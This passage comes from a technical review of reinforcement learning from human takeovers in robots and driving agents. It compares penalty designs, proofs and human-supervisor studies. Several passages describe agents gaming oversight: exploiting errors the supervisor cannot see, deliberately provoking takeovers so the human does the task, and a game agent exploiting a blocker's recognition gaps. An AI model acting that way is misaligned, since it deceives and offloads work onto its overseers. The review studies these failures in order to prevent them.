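P is the probability that the *other* policy would have triggered an intervention, again with earlier interventions counting more. That policy can be the best one possible, which makes this guarantee much more ambitious than RLIF's. With γ = 0.99, if the best policy has a 1% probability of triggering an intervention, SAILR's agent loses at most 2 out of a possible 100, plus e, but if the probability is 50%, it could lose everything. The judge's unnecessary objections can therefore reduce the agent's return by keeping it away from good behaviour. In RLIF's theorem, the effect of a poor judge appears as the reference policy's shortfall.

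The limit on risk is harder to make useful. An η of 0.001 looks strict, but divided by 0.01 it adds ten percentage points to the risk. If the risk estimates are off by as much as 0.001, σ can rise by about 0.002, which adds another 20 points. The learning error e is just as important. A policy within 0.5 of the best possible score, on a scale that goes up to 100, sounds almost perfect. But e appears unchanged in the limit on risk, where 0.5 means 50 percentage points. An agent that triggers a −1 in half its episodes gives up only about 0.5 in penalties, so the total score barely registers it. (A larger penalty makes this term smaller.)

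Wagener and colleagues also prove that the best policy under the penalised rewards never triggers an intervention, however small the penalty is. This requires the judge to accept at least one action in every state. Their rule does, because the action with the lowest estimated risk can't be riskier than the backup policy's choice. The agent can therefore always continue without an intervention, and since task rewards are never negative, continuing is better than taking a penalty and earning nothing more. If the judge forbids every action in some state, the agent can't avoid the penalty there, and the best policy may be to collect rewards on the way to that state and accept the −1 at the end.

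This seems to have happened in one of their experiments. A simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. A simple judge predicted the height after the next action and intervened if it fell outside a slightly narrower range. The robot never broke the limit during training, but it consistently broke it after training, when the judge was gone. Wagener and colleagues think the judge probably left the robot without an acceptable action in some states. A judge that planned several steps ahead allowed a few violations during training, but its agents were consistently safe afterwards.

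### When the teacher stays in control

Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, prove a result that looks almost the same as the surviving part of RLIF's theorem. In their method, TS2C (teacher-student shared control), a trained teacher policy watches a student and takes over when the student's action is worse than the teacher's own by more than a tolerance δ, according to the teacher's Q-function. The value of their joint driving is then at least

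V_teacher − δ/(1 − γ)

The proof again uses the performance-difference lemma. Compared with the teacher, a step where the teacher drives loses nothing, and a step where the student drives loses at most δ.

The guarantee holds even for an untrained student, because the teacher corrects every action that is bad enough. It therefore covers only the student and teacher driving together and doesn't cover the student driving alone. In the experiments, the tolerance was 1.2 and γ was 0.99, so the joint driving could in theory be worse than the teacher's by 120, or six times the reward of 20 for reaching the destination.

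TS2C's rule is more permissive than one that intervenes whenever the student acts differently from the teacher. If the teacher always stays behind a slow car and the student wants to overtake, a rule based on similarity stops the student every time, so the student never practises overtaking. TS2C's rule lets the student overtake if the teacher's Q-function rates the manoeuvre highly enough. Its theoretical guarantee is also better, because the possible loss grows with 1/(1 − γ) instead of 1/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99, these factors are 100 and 10,000.

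For the student alone, Xue and colleagues derive a separate limit. Its distance from the best policy is at most the distance of the joint driving plus

(R_max/(1 − γ)²) × D

where R_max is the largest reward per step. D is the average difference between the two policies' action probabilities, counted only on the steps where the teacher is in control. It is zero if the teacher never takes over. With γ = 0.99, a teacher who controls 5% of the steps and a difference of 1 on each of them, the extra term is 500 × R_max, which is five times the most that any policy can earn. To bring it down to a tenth of that maximum, the teacher could control only 0.1% of the steps.

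This term justifies penalising takeovers in TS2C, even though the student also has a task reward. The student's reward goes down by 1 on the step before each takeover, which encourages it to need the teacher less, so that the training data come closer to what it will experience alone. In a driving simulator with held-out test roads, students reached similar scores with good, mediocre and poor teachers, and did better than the imperfect teachers. Xue and colleagues varied the method's settings and found that the takeover penalty was important for this performance. But the task reward also rewarded speed and progress, which gave the students an incentive to outdo a poor teacher, and RLIF's agent has no such incentive.

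## When is the penalty alone enough to teach the task?

RLIF gives a reward of −1 for a takeover and 0 otherwise, so any policy that provokes no takeover earns the maximum total of 0. If nobody steps in, a robot that never touches the towel earns as much as one that folds it perfectly. The penalty alone therefore teaches the task only if the person takes over whenever the robot isn't doing it.

Luo and colleagues prove that raising the tolerance can only enlarge the set of tied policies. (They state the lemma the other way round, but their proof supports this version.) In the earlier example with one good and one bad action, an agent must pick the good action at least 70% of the time to be in the set when the tolerance is 0.1, but only at least 50% of the time when it is 0.3.

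When several policies tie on the penalty, the one the agent learns depends on other factors, such as its starting data or an extra term in the learning algorithm. RLIF's algorithm builds on soft actor-critic, which adds a bonus for unpredictable actions. On its own, that bonus would favour the most erratic behaviour that the person tolerates.

### A corridor with a hazard and a goal

Suppose an agent starts in a corridor, with a hazard four squares to its left and a goal four squares to its right. It can step left, step right or stay, and the episode ends when it reaches the goal. If the agent reaches the square next to the hazard, a person takes over, puts it back at the start and lets it continue. The discount factor is 0.9, and the reset takes no time.

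An agent that always walks left gets −1 on every third step, so its return is

−(0.9² + 0.9⁵ + 0.9⁸ + …) = −0.81/(1 − 0.729) ≈ −3.0

An agent that walks to the goal gets 0, and so does an agent that never moves.

If the person also steps in after every three steps in a row without progress, returns the agent to the start, and restarts the count, standing still is worth −3.0 too. Reaching the goal is still worth 0.

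| Behaviour | Person guards only the hazard | Person also objects to three steps without progress |
|---|---|---|
| Walk right to the goal | 0 | 0 |
| Stay, stay, step right, and repeat | 0 | 0 |
| Step right, step left, and repeat | 0 | 0 or −2.1 |
| Stand still | 0 | −3.0 |
| Walk left | −3.0 | −3.0 |

The result in the third row depends on what the person counts as progress. If any step to the right counts, the agent can move back and forth between two squares forever without a takeover, but if only reaching a new square counts, every fourth step triggers one. The agent in the second row takes twelve steps to reach the goal instead of four, but it still ties with the fastest agent because the person never required it to go faster.

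The agent's state must now include a record of its progress. If the agent sees only its current square, it can't distinguish the third step of standing still from the first, though only the third brings a reward of −1. It therefore learns an average value of about −3.3 for standing still. This averaging is harmless here because standing still is a bad choice anyway.

But a good action can also be penalized. Suppose the agent steps right, pauses, slips back to the start and then steps right again. That last step reaches no new square and is the third without progress, so it gets the −1, although the same step from the same square was not penalized the first time. A count of steps without progress or a few recent camera images would let the agent distinguish the two situations. The agent needs this information with real supervisors because, as Teegavarapu and colleagues found, people tend to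 step in when progress stalls.

A judge with a perfectly accurate Q-function can also overlook standing still. Suppose the task reward is 1 for reaching the goal. Walking right immediately is worth 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, and waiting one step first is worth 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. The difference is 0.07, so a judge with a tolerance of 0.1 accepts the pause. It accepts each later pause for the same reason, so the agent can wait forever without a penalty. Theorem 6.3 allows this because its bound on the loss is 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, which is more than the whole task is worth.

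The closest observed case is Zhang and colleagues' cabinet-opening run, where the original RLIF got worse without a task reward. The limit on takeovers may also have contributed.

### Errors the person cannot see

*TORL-VLA* (2026) trains a robot with pressure sensors in its fingertips to put a cup into a tight holder, close a latch and handle an egg. In such tasks, the camera image can look close to success even after the contact has gone wrong, and a person watching the robot often can't see the problem either. If the robot squeezes an egg too hard but doesn't crack it, nobody steps in, so the hard grip gets the same reward as a gentle one.

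When the person notices an error only some of the time, the penalties can favour the worse behaviour instead of merely tying. Suppose the agent is still learning a careful grip, and one attempt in ten fails visibly, for an average penalty of −0.1 per attempt. A sloppy grip always damages the object slightly, but the person notices only one time in fifty, so its average penalty is smaller, at −0.02. The Road Runner agent in the HIRL experiments similarly exploited gaps in the blocker's recognition.

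Better sensors on the robot don't solve this problem by themselves, because the penalty still depends on what the person notices. Showing the person the pressure readings might solve it.

### Leaving the work to the person

An agent could also provoke one takeover early and let the person do the rest. Suppose an agent that is still clumsy triggers takeovers after steps 10, 25 and 40 of an episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, its return is

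−(0.99⁹ + 0.99²⁴ + 0.99³⁹) ≈ −2.4

If the agent does something alarming on the first step and the person then stays in control until the end of the episode, the agent's return is only −1. Some learning algorithms credit an action with the sum of all the rewards that follow it in the episode, and these would teach the agent to provoke the takeover. The agent would be unable to do the task once the person had left.

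RLIF uses the temporal-difference update instead. For the step that provoked the takeover, the target is

−1 + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

The state s′ is where the person took over, but π(s′) is the action the agent would choose there, so the second term estimates what would happen if the agent continued by itself. If it would go on to need the same three takeovers, the target is −1 + 0.99 × (−2.4) ≈ −3.4, which is worse than the −2.4 for avoiding the takeover. The calculation doesn't include the person's good driving. As long as the agent is expected to need less than one takeover per step, an extra takeover that doesn't put it in a better position lowers its return.

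This protection depends on how accurately Q(s′, π(s′)) is estimated, but the data from that moment contain the person's action, not the agent's. *TORL-VLA* raises this problem for robots with a task reward. A poor action leads to a takeover, the person completes the task, and the critic may credit the poor action with the success. An accurate Q-function would credit the action only with what the agent itself could still achieve from there, but the estimates are rarely that accurate early in training.

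*TORL-VLA* adds a second critic. The robot acts in short chunks of several steps. If the policy controlled most of one chunk and the person controlled most of the next, the second critic's target for the earlier chunk is the reward collected in it minus a fixed penalty, with no future value added. The person's later success therefore doesn't raise this critic's estimate for the action that made the takeover necessary. The ordinary critic is also used and still learns from the whole episode.

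Rewarding the person's steps creates a similar leak. Teegavarapu and colleagues add a bonus to the steps under human control so that the agent explores what the person did. With a single critic, the update passes the bonus back to the failing steps before the takeover. In their example on a 20 × 20 grid, the inflated values spread to all the visited squares, and the agent got stuck before reaching the goal. To prevent this, they take the future value from a separate critic trained without the bonus. In simulated robot tasks, success then stayed stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, whereas with one critic it fell as the bonus grew.

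In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) also warn that a driving agent may come to rely on its overseer. If the agent has a task reward, it may keep acting dangerously so that an expert program takes over and earns the reward for it. Their agent uses soft actor-critic, which relies on temporal-difference updates, but they evidently didn't consider these updates sufficient protection, because they also set a limit on expert interventions and penalise the agent for exceeding it.

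The way a system stores takeovers could explain how such an agent benefits. If the records pair the agent's rejected action with the result of the expert's action, steering towards a wall appears to keep the car on the road. A correctly calculated temporal-difference update would then credit the wrong action. RLIF avoids this by storing the action that the robot carried out.

In *HAIM-DRL* (2024), another driving method, the car tended to drive straight towards the edge of the road when the researchers removed the mechanism that minimises takeovers. They conclude that the agent had learned to exploit the human's readiness to take over, and cite two earlier studies with similar results. But a car that has never learned to steer would also drive straight off the road, so the behaviour alone doesn't prove their explanation. In both driving methods, the problem arises when takeovers aren't penalised,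 so neither is evidence against a takeover penalty.

### A grid where the penalty was enough

Luo and colleagues' 6 × 6 grid is the clearest case of a penalty teaching a whole task. The hidden task reward was between −0.1 and 0 on squares along the correct route and between −1 and −0.1 on all others, so a good policy had to follow the route precisely. The agent learned high values along the route and low values elsewhere from the takeovers alone.

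In this grid, the judge's Q-function was based on the hidden reward, so the judge could object to a wrong move on any square, even if the move wasn't dangerous. A person who guards only the hazard in the corridor doesn't show which moves are wrong elsewhere.

Exploration is also easier on a small grid. If every untried move starts with a value of 0, the highest possible when the only reward is a penalty, the agent has a reason to try each move until it brings a penalty. A neural network supports this exploration less reliably, because a penalty in one state also changes the estimates for similar states, including those for moves the agent hasn't tried.

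### Random takeovers also taught something

In the larger simulations, it is harder to tell what the penalty contributed. Luo and colleagues repeated their experiments with an expert who took over at random moments, regardless of how well the agent was doing. The last column shows the results of simply imitating the starting data.

| Task | Well-timed takeovers, average | Random takeovers, average | Random takeovers with the best, middle and worst driver | Imitation |
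|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 78 | 35 | 43, 34, 28 | 54 |
| Walker2d | 104 | 67 | 107, 76, 19 | 44 |
| Hopper | 109 | 91 | 94, 104, 75 | 65 |

On the pen task, RLIF with random takeovers did worse than imitation, so the timing clearly mattered. On Hopper, RLIF beat imitation by 44 points with well-timed takeovers and still by 26 with random ones. On Walker2d, the margins were 59 and 23 points, respectively.

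A random penalty can help because, if only the step before a takeover gets the −1, the penalty always falls on a step that the agent controlled. Luo and colleagues describe three random schedules, in which the agent keeps control for up to ten, five or two steps before the next takeover. The average reward for the agent's steps is then about −0.18, −0.33 or −0.67, compared with 0 for the expert's steps. These rewards favour the expert's actions whether they are good or bad.

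The Walker2d scores fit this explanation well. With drivers at 110%, 70% and 20%, the agent scored 107, 76 and 19, as if it had copied them. The Hopper scores don't fit, because the agent still reached 75 with a driver at 15%. The 76 and the 75 are very uncertain, with spreads of 50 and 29 points.

The timing of takeovers made almost no difference when the Walker2d driver was excellent. RLIF scored 109 with well-timed takeovers and 107 with random ones. With the worst driver, it scored 103 with well-timed takeovers and 19 with random ones. The penalties don't explain all of this 84-point difference, because timing also affects the data. Well-timed takeovers become rarer as the agent improves, while random ones keep adding a bad driver's steps, all with the best possible label.

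Timing the takeovers well also didn't help every learning algorithm. When IQL replaced RLPD, good timing helped only on the pen task. With the best Walker2d driver, IQL scored 20 with well-timed takeovers and 80 with random ones. IQL apparently benefited more from many examples of good driving than from information about when the expert objected.

### Demonstrations with a reward of zero

Luo and colleagues put expert-level runs into the buffer before training, all with rewards of 0, which is the best reward available in RLIF. Once the agent's own attempts bring penalties, the demonstrated actions look better by comparison.

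Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019) use this effect on purpose in *SQIL* (soft Q imitation learning). They give every demonstrated step a reward of +1 and every step the agent takes a reward of 0. An ordinary off-policy algorithm then learns from both, with half of each training batch coming from the demonstrations. The agent learns to imitate the expert, and also to return to states from the demonstrations when it has strayed, because those states lead to the +1 steps.

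Subtracting 1 from every SQIL reward gives 0 for the demonstrations and −1 for the agent's own steps. In an endless task, this changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so SQIL is the same as RLIF with a person who objects to every step the agent takes. An ordinary RLIF supervisor is more useful because the agent's own steps earn 0 once the person stops objecting to them. SQIL still gives the agent's steps −1 even when they are as good as the expert's, which is one reason it draws half of each batch from the demonstrations.

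Reddy and colleagues show that an agent can learn a lot from constant rewards, using a method called SQIL. In a racing game, they started the car at a right angle to the track, a position absent from the demonstrations. SQIL scored 375, close to the expert's 480, while plain imitation scored −45 and tended to drive into the grass. In a lunar landing game with unfamiliar starting positions, SQIL succeeded in 89% of episodes and plain imitation in 7%.

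In the landing game, SQIL relies on both the agent's own practice steps and value passing back from later steps. Its success rate fell from 89% to 12% without the practice steps, and to 41% with a discount factor of 0, which stops value from passing back. RLIF has both, so its zero-labelled runs could plausibly work as an imitation signal. But this is an inference from how the two methods work, and Luo and colleagues didn't test it.

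The starting runs might also help without any penalties. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2023) reports that algorithms trained only on fixed datasets can learn good policies even when every reward is zero or has the wrong sign. These algorithms are pessimistic about anything the data don't cover, so they learn to stay close to the behaviour in the data, which may already be good. This explanation fits RLIF less well because its agent practises for itself, and Li describes algorithms that do so as sensitive to the choice of reward.

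Imitation can't explain all of these results, either. On Walker2d, the runs with random takeovers and those with well-timed takeovers started from the same kind of expert data, but with the worst driver, only the well-timed runs ended with a good policy. The real robot learned to insert the peg even though its five starting runs were suboptimal. AGSA's agent learned to walk without training on the actions of its simulated humans, although those humans had access to the true task reward.

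To separate these effects, researchers could run RLIF with and without the starting data, using three kinds of labels in each case. The first would keep the −1 on the step before each takeover. The second would keep the takeovers at the same well-chosen moments but assign the same number of penalties to random steps of the agent. The third would set every reward to 0. If the agent did equally well with correctly placed and scattered penalties, it would be learning mainly from the difference between its own steps and everyone else's. If it failed only without the starting data, the demonstrations in that data would be providing information about the task that the takeovers don't.

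### Conditions for learning from the penalty alone

- The person must object to a lack of progress as well as to danger. In the corridor, this is what separates standing still, at −3.0, from reaching the goal, at 0.
- A judge who rates single actions needs a tolerance smaller than the cost of one wasted step. With a tolerance of 0.1, the agent in the corridor could wait forever.
- The agent's state has to contain what the person reacts to. Otherwise a correct step to the right can get the blame for an earlier pause.
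- The person has to notice the errors that matter. An overly hard grip on an egg brings no penalty if nobody can see it.
- The update must value the agent's own continuation and not the person's driving. An agent that learns from whole-episode returns would prefer one early takeover, at −1, to its own attempt, at −2.4.
- Takeovers have to follow bad behaviour more often than good, especially if the person drives badly. With the worst Walker2d driver, RLIF scored 103 with well-timed takeovers and 19 with random ones.
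- If several policies avoid all takeovers, something else has to favour the one that does the task. LaND's sidewalk robot had built-in forward motion, and RLIF's starting demonstrations may have played a similar role.

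## Do people take over when the methods assume they do?

Luo and colleagues simulate an intervener that rates each action on its own, regardless of how the previous few seconds went. Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded people supervising a robot as it learned, and found that the supervisors seem to react to a run of steps rather than a single bad one.

### Eight people and a simulated arm

Eight people who had controlled robots remotely before each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks. The 24 training runs contain about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 steps. The arm learned with HIL-SERL, so it had a task reward and no takeover penalty. The participants watched two camera views and took over with a 3D mouse.

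To analyse the takeovers, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task and used its value estimates, Q\* for actions and V\* for states. The only reward was for finishing the task, so a state's value is roughly γⁿ, where n is the number of steps still needed. With γ = 0.99, a state 50 steps from the goal has a value of about 0.61.

The researchers first divided the value of the agent's action by the value of the reference policy's action in the same state. This ratio was almost the same when people took over as when they didn't. They then measured progress as V\*(now) − V\*(k steps ago). Progress was lower before takeovers than at other times, for every participant and every task.

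A single action can reveal very little. An action that wastes one step has a ratio of 0.99, which is hard to tell from 1. If a robot 50 steps from the goal wastes nine steps in a row, each ratio is still 0.99, but the robot's value stays at 0.61 when it should have risen to 0.66. Someone who watches for several seconds can notice a slow failure that they couldn't detect from any single action.

However, the finding may partly reflect the instructions. The researchers taught participants an intervention protocol beforehand, and they describe participants as stepping in when the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the protocol asked for this, the result is weaker evidence of what people would do unprompted.

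### How good the corrections were

The researchers rated each correction by dividing the number of steps to the goal after the person's action by the number after the best action. A perfect action scores 1, and worse actions score higher. Recorded demonstrations averaged 1.91 and corrections averaged 3.16.

Taken literally, the average would mean that a correction turns a distance of 20 steps into 63, a large increase for one small movement. States close to the goal probably raise the average, because an action that adds four steps when the goal is two steps away already scores 3. Errors in Q\* could also raise it, since a stuck robot may be in a state that the reference policy rarely visited.

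A second measure covers whole stretches of human control and depends less on single actions. It is the number of steps the robot moves closer to the goal per step of human control, and an expert scores about 1. People scored less than 1 in 83% of the stretches, and in 30% they left the robot further from the goal than when they took over. This supports RLIF's premise that the person who takes over may control the robot poorly.

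The corrections also differed from what the robot eventually learned to do. The final policy's actions had Q\* values at least as high as the person's in the same states. Since the people and the final policies both succeeded about 70–80% of the time, Teegavarapu and colleagues think the people and the policies had settled on different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. The person can't see which of the two the robot is getting good at. But the lower values alone don't prove that the solutions differed, because a clumsy version of the same grasp would also have a lower value.

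### A formula based on progress

The researchers turned their first finding into a new simulated intervener. The probability of a takeover is

- α, if V\*(now) − V\*(k steps ago) < δ
- β, otherwise

They tried every k from 1 to 32 and thresholds δ from −0.5 to 0.5, and kept the pair that best predicted the recorded takeovers. The result was k = 9 and δ = −0.158, with α at about 0.6.

A robot that stands still has a change in value of 0, which isn't below the threshold of −0.158, so the formula doesn't count standing still as a reason to take over. To fall below the threshold, a robot 20 steps from the goal would have to end up about 41 steps away within nine steps, as might happen if it dropped the object. With these settings the formula models setbacks, although the researchers call it a model of stalled progress. Their recordings do include takeovers after the value had only levelled off,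 so people may object to stalls as well, but the fitted formula doesn't capture that.

They then compared the formula with a rule like RLIF's, which reacts to a single bad action, and with random guessing. The progress formula flagged 61% of the actual interventions, and 17.5% of its flags were correct. For the single-action rule, the figures were 45% and 11.4%. Random guesses were right 8.4% of the time, which is also how common interventions were in the data. From these numbers one can work out how often people intervened with and without a flag:

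| Rule | Moments flagged | Interventions when flagged | Interventions when not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in value over nine steps | 29% | 17.5% | 4.6% |
| Single bad action | 33% | 11.4% | 6.9% |
| RLIF's simulated intervener | Depends on the agent | 95% | 5% |

The penalty relies on bad actions leading to takeovers more often than good ones. In RLIF's simulations, the difference was 90 percentage points. With these people, it was 4.5 points for single actions. With such a small difference, the agent would need far more takeovers to tell good actions from bad ones.

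The comparison is rough because the recorded figures may count every step of a takeover, not just its start. Teegavarapu and colleagues also describe tuning only their own formula. They say they used "held-out" data for both tuning and testing, so it is unclear whether the two sets were separate. The progress formula is probably better than the single-action rule, but more than four fifths of its flags were false alarms.

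### Ranking six algorithms

A simulated intervener can be useful even if it predicts individual takeovers badly, as long as the algorithms that do well with it also do well with people. Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise six algorithms and ranked the algorithms by their final success rate. They then repeated the training with simulated interveners and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation,

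ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of algorithms and d is the difference between an algorithm's two ranks. The progress formula gave exactly the same order as the people, so ρ was 1.0. The random and single-action interveners agreed less well.

With six algorithms, swapping two neighbours lowers ρ to 0.94, so one close result can decide whether the match is perfect. A perfect match is unlikely to be pure luck, because there are 720 possible orders, but a random order is easy to beat. Three of the algorithms are variants of one method (Q-OIL, Q-OIL without imitation, and Q-OIL without its bonus). Two others, RLIF and HIL-SERL, failed to learn with people, so their order depends on small differences between poor results. The researchers had also fitted the formula to takeovers on the same family of tasks. Even a correct ranking doesn't show that the simulated takeovers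 came at the right moments.

### Other studies of when people step in

In a larger study, *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) analysed 3,585 corrections by 120 people who watched a real robot arm put blocks into holes of matching shape and colour. The participants thought the robot was learning from them, but it followed planned paths, some of which led to the wrong hole or slightly missed the right one.

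A neural network predicted whether and when each person would first step in. It did better when given seven features of the robot's motion, such as its direction and how clearly it revealed the robot's goal, than when given path efficiency alone. Wang and colleagues conclude that people's decisions depend on what the robot did earlier as well as on its current state. But both versions of the network received the whole path as input, so the comparison shows that people respond to more than efficiency but doesn't test whether the earlier part of the path matters.

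The predictions improved when the researchers left out the robot's distance from the goal. This could still fit the idea that people watch progress, because a robot can be far from the goal and approaching it quickly. Some predictions got worse when the researchers left out whether the robot was heading straight for the goal, which is closer to a measure of progress.

People also intervened late, with only 6.5% of the corrections coming in the first 70% of the path. If a robot heads for the wrong hole from the start and the person waits until it has nearly arrived, most of the actions that should be penalized happened long before the correction.

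A supervisor's opinion of the agent also affects when they intervene. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), an earlier study of the same recordings, found that people intervened earlier, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seemed more competent.

Parents show the opposite pattern. In *When Bayesians take over* (2025), Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues watched 60 parents while their four- or five-year-old children put on unfamiliar hockey clothes, and counted how many of the task's 11 parts the parents did for the child. Parents took over more if they thought the child was less capable and if the part was harder. They took over less if they had been told in a note that dressing teaches children useful skills.

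The researchers model the parent as someone who is unsure of the child's chance of success per attempt and becomes more pessimistic with every failure. The expected chance is a/(a + b), where a and b describe the parent's initial belief and each failure adds 1 to b. The parent lets the child continue as long as

−cost of waiting + chance × reward for success + (1 − chance) × value after another failure

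is at least as high as the value of taking over. Suppose a and b both start at 1, waiting costs 0.1 per attempt, the child's success is worth 1, and taking over is worth 0. The parent takes over once the chance falls below 10%, which happens after nine failures. If the parent values the learning and the child's success is worth 2, it takes 19 failures. If the parent is sceptical from the start, with b at 4, it takes only six.

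Parents aren't robot operators, and they rated their child's skill after the task, so what they had just seen may have influenced the ratings. But the model shows a problem with takeover penalties that a better Q-function for the judge wouldn't fix. The same fumbling can earn an agent a −1 from a sceptical supervisor and a 0 from a patient one. A supervisor can also change their mind about the agent during training, while the old penalties stay in the replay buffer.

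### Which actions get the penalty

People who take over after several seconds without progress give RLIF a penalty for waiting that its theory doesn't guarantee. A judge who rates single actions may let the agent in the corridor wait forever. The evidence that people take over for lack of progress is moderate, because the participants may have been told to watch for slow progress and the fitted formula responds only to a substantial loss of value.

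But if people react to the last nine steps, the ninth isn't necessarily the bad one. Suppose a robot loses its grip on a can, wanders for a few steps, and is turning back towards the can when the person takes over. RLIF puts the −1 on the turn back, which may be the best of those moves. In the recorded corrections, Q\* was higher for the person's action than for the robot's in only 52% to 70% of cases, depending on the participant.

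The penalty can still help even when it is misplaced. A dropped can is visible in the camera image, and if takeovers are more common when the can is on the floor, temporal-difference updates will lower the value of the actions that tend to drop it. This works less well for a stall, which may look like ordinary work in any single image.

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) proposes two patterns for how a person sees the robot's behaviour in the steps before a correction. The behaviour may get steadily worse, or it may improve up to a peak and then get worse. If the second pattern is right, the steps before the peak deserve no blame, even if they came shortly before the takeover. Both patterns are hypotheses based on psychological research, including the finding that people judge an experience largely by its most intense moment and its end.

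### A bonus for the person's actions

Teegavarapu and colleagues drew a different conclusion from their recordings. Their method, Q-OIL, gives a bonus to the person's steps instead of penalising the agent's.

It trains two critics. The task critic learns only from the task reward, with the target

r + γ Q_task(s′, π(s′))

The optimistic critic adds the bonus b if the person was in control, but takes its estimate of the future from the task critic:

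r + b + γ Q_task(s′, π(s′))

The policy chooses actions that the optimistic critic rates highly. It also imitates the person's actions a little, with a weight of 0.1.

With a bonus of 0.025, the agent prefers the person's action unless it adds more than two or three steps near the goal, or about seven at a distance of 100. An extra step matters less far from the goal because the discount has already shrunk the reward. The agent can therefore ignore a very bad correction.

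With a single critic, an action's estimated value could include another bonus at every future step, up to a total of 0.025/(1 − 0.99) = 2.5, although finishing the task is worth at most 1. With two critics, an action can gain only 0.025, and nothing passes back to the actions that provoked the takeover.

The researchers are only partly right that the bonus fades by itself as takeovers become rare and the person's steps make up a smaller share of the replay buffer. An action that only the person has taken keeps its whole bonus, however rarely it comes up in training. It gradually loses the bonus if the agent takes the same action and gets no bonus for it. With a bonus of 0.025, this hardly matters.

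Q-OIL needs a task reward, so it can't replace RLIF in tasks without one. It also relies more on the driver. In simulations, Q-OIL's performance dropped with worse drivers, but less than that of the other methods. With perfect drivers, most methods did well, including HG-DAgger.

### Trials with people

Four people then supervised all six algorithms on two simulated tasks, lifting an object and moving a can, for 48 runs in total. Training lasted 8,000 steps for lifting and 12,000 for the can. Q-OIL reached the highest success rates and needed fewer interventions than the other methods. HG-DAgger made some progress, but copying poor corrections hurt its performance. Neither RLIF nor HIL-SERL learned the tasks in the time available.

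On a single real arm, Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50% higher than those of the other methods on three tasks: putting a pen in a bowl, opening a shirt button and inserting a peg. One person supervised all the training. The researchers also used Q-OIL to improve a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that controls a robot from camera images and instructions, on two tasks for a pair of arms. They compared it with reinforcement learning plus imitation of the corrections, which is Q-OIL without the bonus:

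| Task | Success with bonus | Success without bonus | Steps under human control, with and without bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 50% of 30 trials | 0% of 30 trials | 18.1%, 25.2% |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube | 70% of 10 trials | 30% of 10 trials | 10.7%, 23.8% |

The difference on the bottle task is too large to be due to luck in the test trials, but each figure seems to come from one training run, and another run might have turned out differently. Seven successes against three on the coffee task is weak evidence. The comparison didn't include RLIF.

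### Was it a fair test of RLIF?

RLIF's failure in the 48 runs isn't a test of the penalty alone. Teegavarapu and colleagues state that all methods used the same reward definitions unless otherwise noted, so RLIF probably received the task reward as well. They tested Q-OIL with a wide range of bonuses, but they don't give the size of RLIF's penalty or say whether they tuned it. With a success reward of 1, a penalty of 1 would have a very different effect from a penalty of 0.025.

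They also ran all six algorithms with a simulated intervener that reacts to single bad actions, much like the one RLIF was designed around. They report the results only as learning curves, and their comments on the curves say that HG-DAgger did well with this intervener and HIL-SERL did worse, but don't discuss RLIF. Pronovost and colleagues used a similar intervener, and their method, RIFT, beat RLIF, most clearly when the starting policy was good and the interventions carried little information. RIFT also uses a takeover penalty, so its advantage comes from staying close to the starting policy.

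HIL-SERL has no takeover penalty and failed too, which suggests that the penalty wasn't the main problem. The other four algorithms draw the policy towards the person's actions, through imitation, a bonus or both. With only 8,000 to 12,000 steps and a reward that comes at the end, even rough guidance towards good actions may help more than knowing which steps to avoid.

These results are hard to reconcile with RLIF's success on a real robot, where it learned to insert a peg in 20 minutes. At ten actions per second, that is at most 12,000 steps, and fewer excluding resets and pauses, so RLIF didn't have more training steps there than in simulation. But the robot's episodes lasted at most 50 steps, while the longer of the two simulated tasks took about 400. Over 400 steps, a discount factor of 0.99 shrinks a penalty to 2% of its size. The robot's operator also knew the system well and may have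 stepped in soon after each mistake, which is when penalizing the previous action makes the most sense.

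## Where should the penalty fall, and how large should it be beside a task reward?

RLIF assigns a reward of −1 to the step before a takeover and no reward to any other step in its data. Designers who also have a task reward have tried placing the penalty elsewhere, and they have to decide how large it should be relative to the reward for success.

### Penalising every step under human control

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Practical Policy Optimization in Navigation*, taught a drone to fly past obstacles towards a goal. The reward at each step was

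max(5 + 20·v_goal − 50·v², 0) − 5g

where v is the drone's speed in metres per second, v_goal is its speed towards the goal, and g is 1 while an expert is in control and 0 otherwise.

Flying straight at the goal at 0.2 m/s earns 7 per step, the maximum, and hovering earns 5. The same straight flight earns only 2 when the expert is in control, a penalty of 5 per step. The total penalty for a 20-step takeover is therefore 100, whereas RLIF's is 1 for a takeover of any length. Without discounting, perfect flying earns 4,200 in a 600-step episode and hovering earns 3,000, so flying earns more than hovering as long as the expert controls fewer than 240 steps.

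The expert chose the actions on the penalised steps, so the agent has to learn from what came before. Wang and colleagues used a policy gradient method, which makes an action more likely if the rewards after it were higher than expected. The training minimises

−(sum over the agent's steps of Ψ × log π(a|s)) + 2 × (sum over the expert's steps of the squared difference between the agent's and the expert's action)

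Here Ψ is how much better things went after the action than a value network had predicted. The first sum leaves out the expert's steps, but their penalties lower Ψ for the agent's steps before the takeover. The second sum teaches the agent to copy the expert during takeovers. (The main formula in the paper has the wrong sign for this term, but the appendix has the right one.)

In simulation, a path planner did the expert's flying. A classifier decided when to take over, and the researchers had trained it on 50,000 frames in which people supervised an imperfect drone. This expert prevented about 95% of collisions, and the researchers discarded the episodes with the remaining ones, so the agent never experienced a crash. They then tested it without the expert on ten new courses:

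| Method | Flights with a collision |
|---|---|
| Imitation from recordings | 40% |
| DAgger | 24% |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for collisions | 22.5% |
| Takeover penalty without imitation | 42% |
| Takeover penalty with imitation | 0% |

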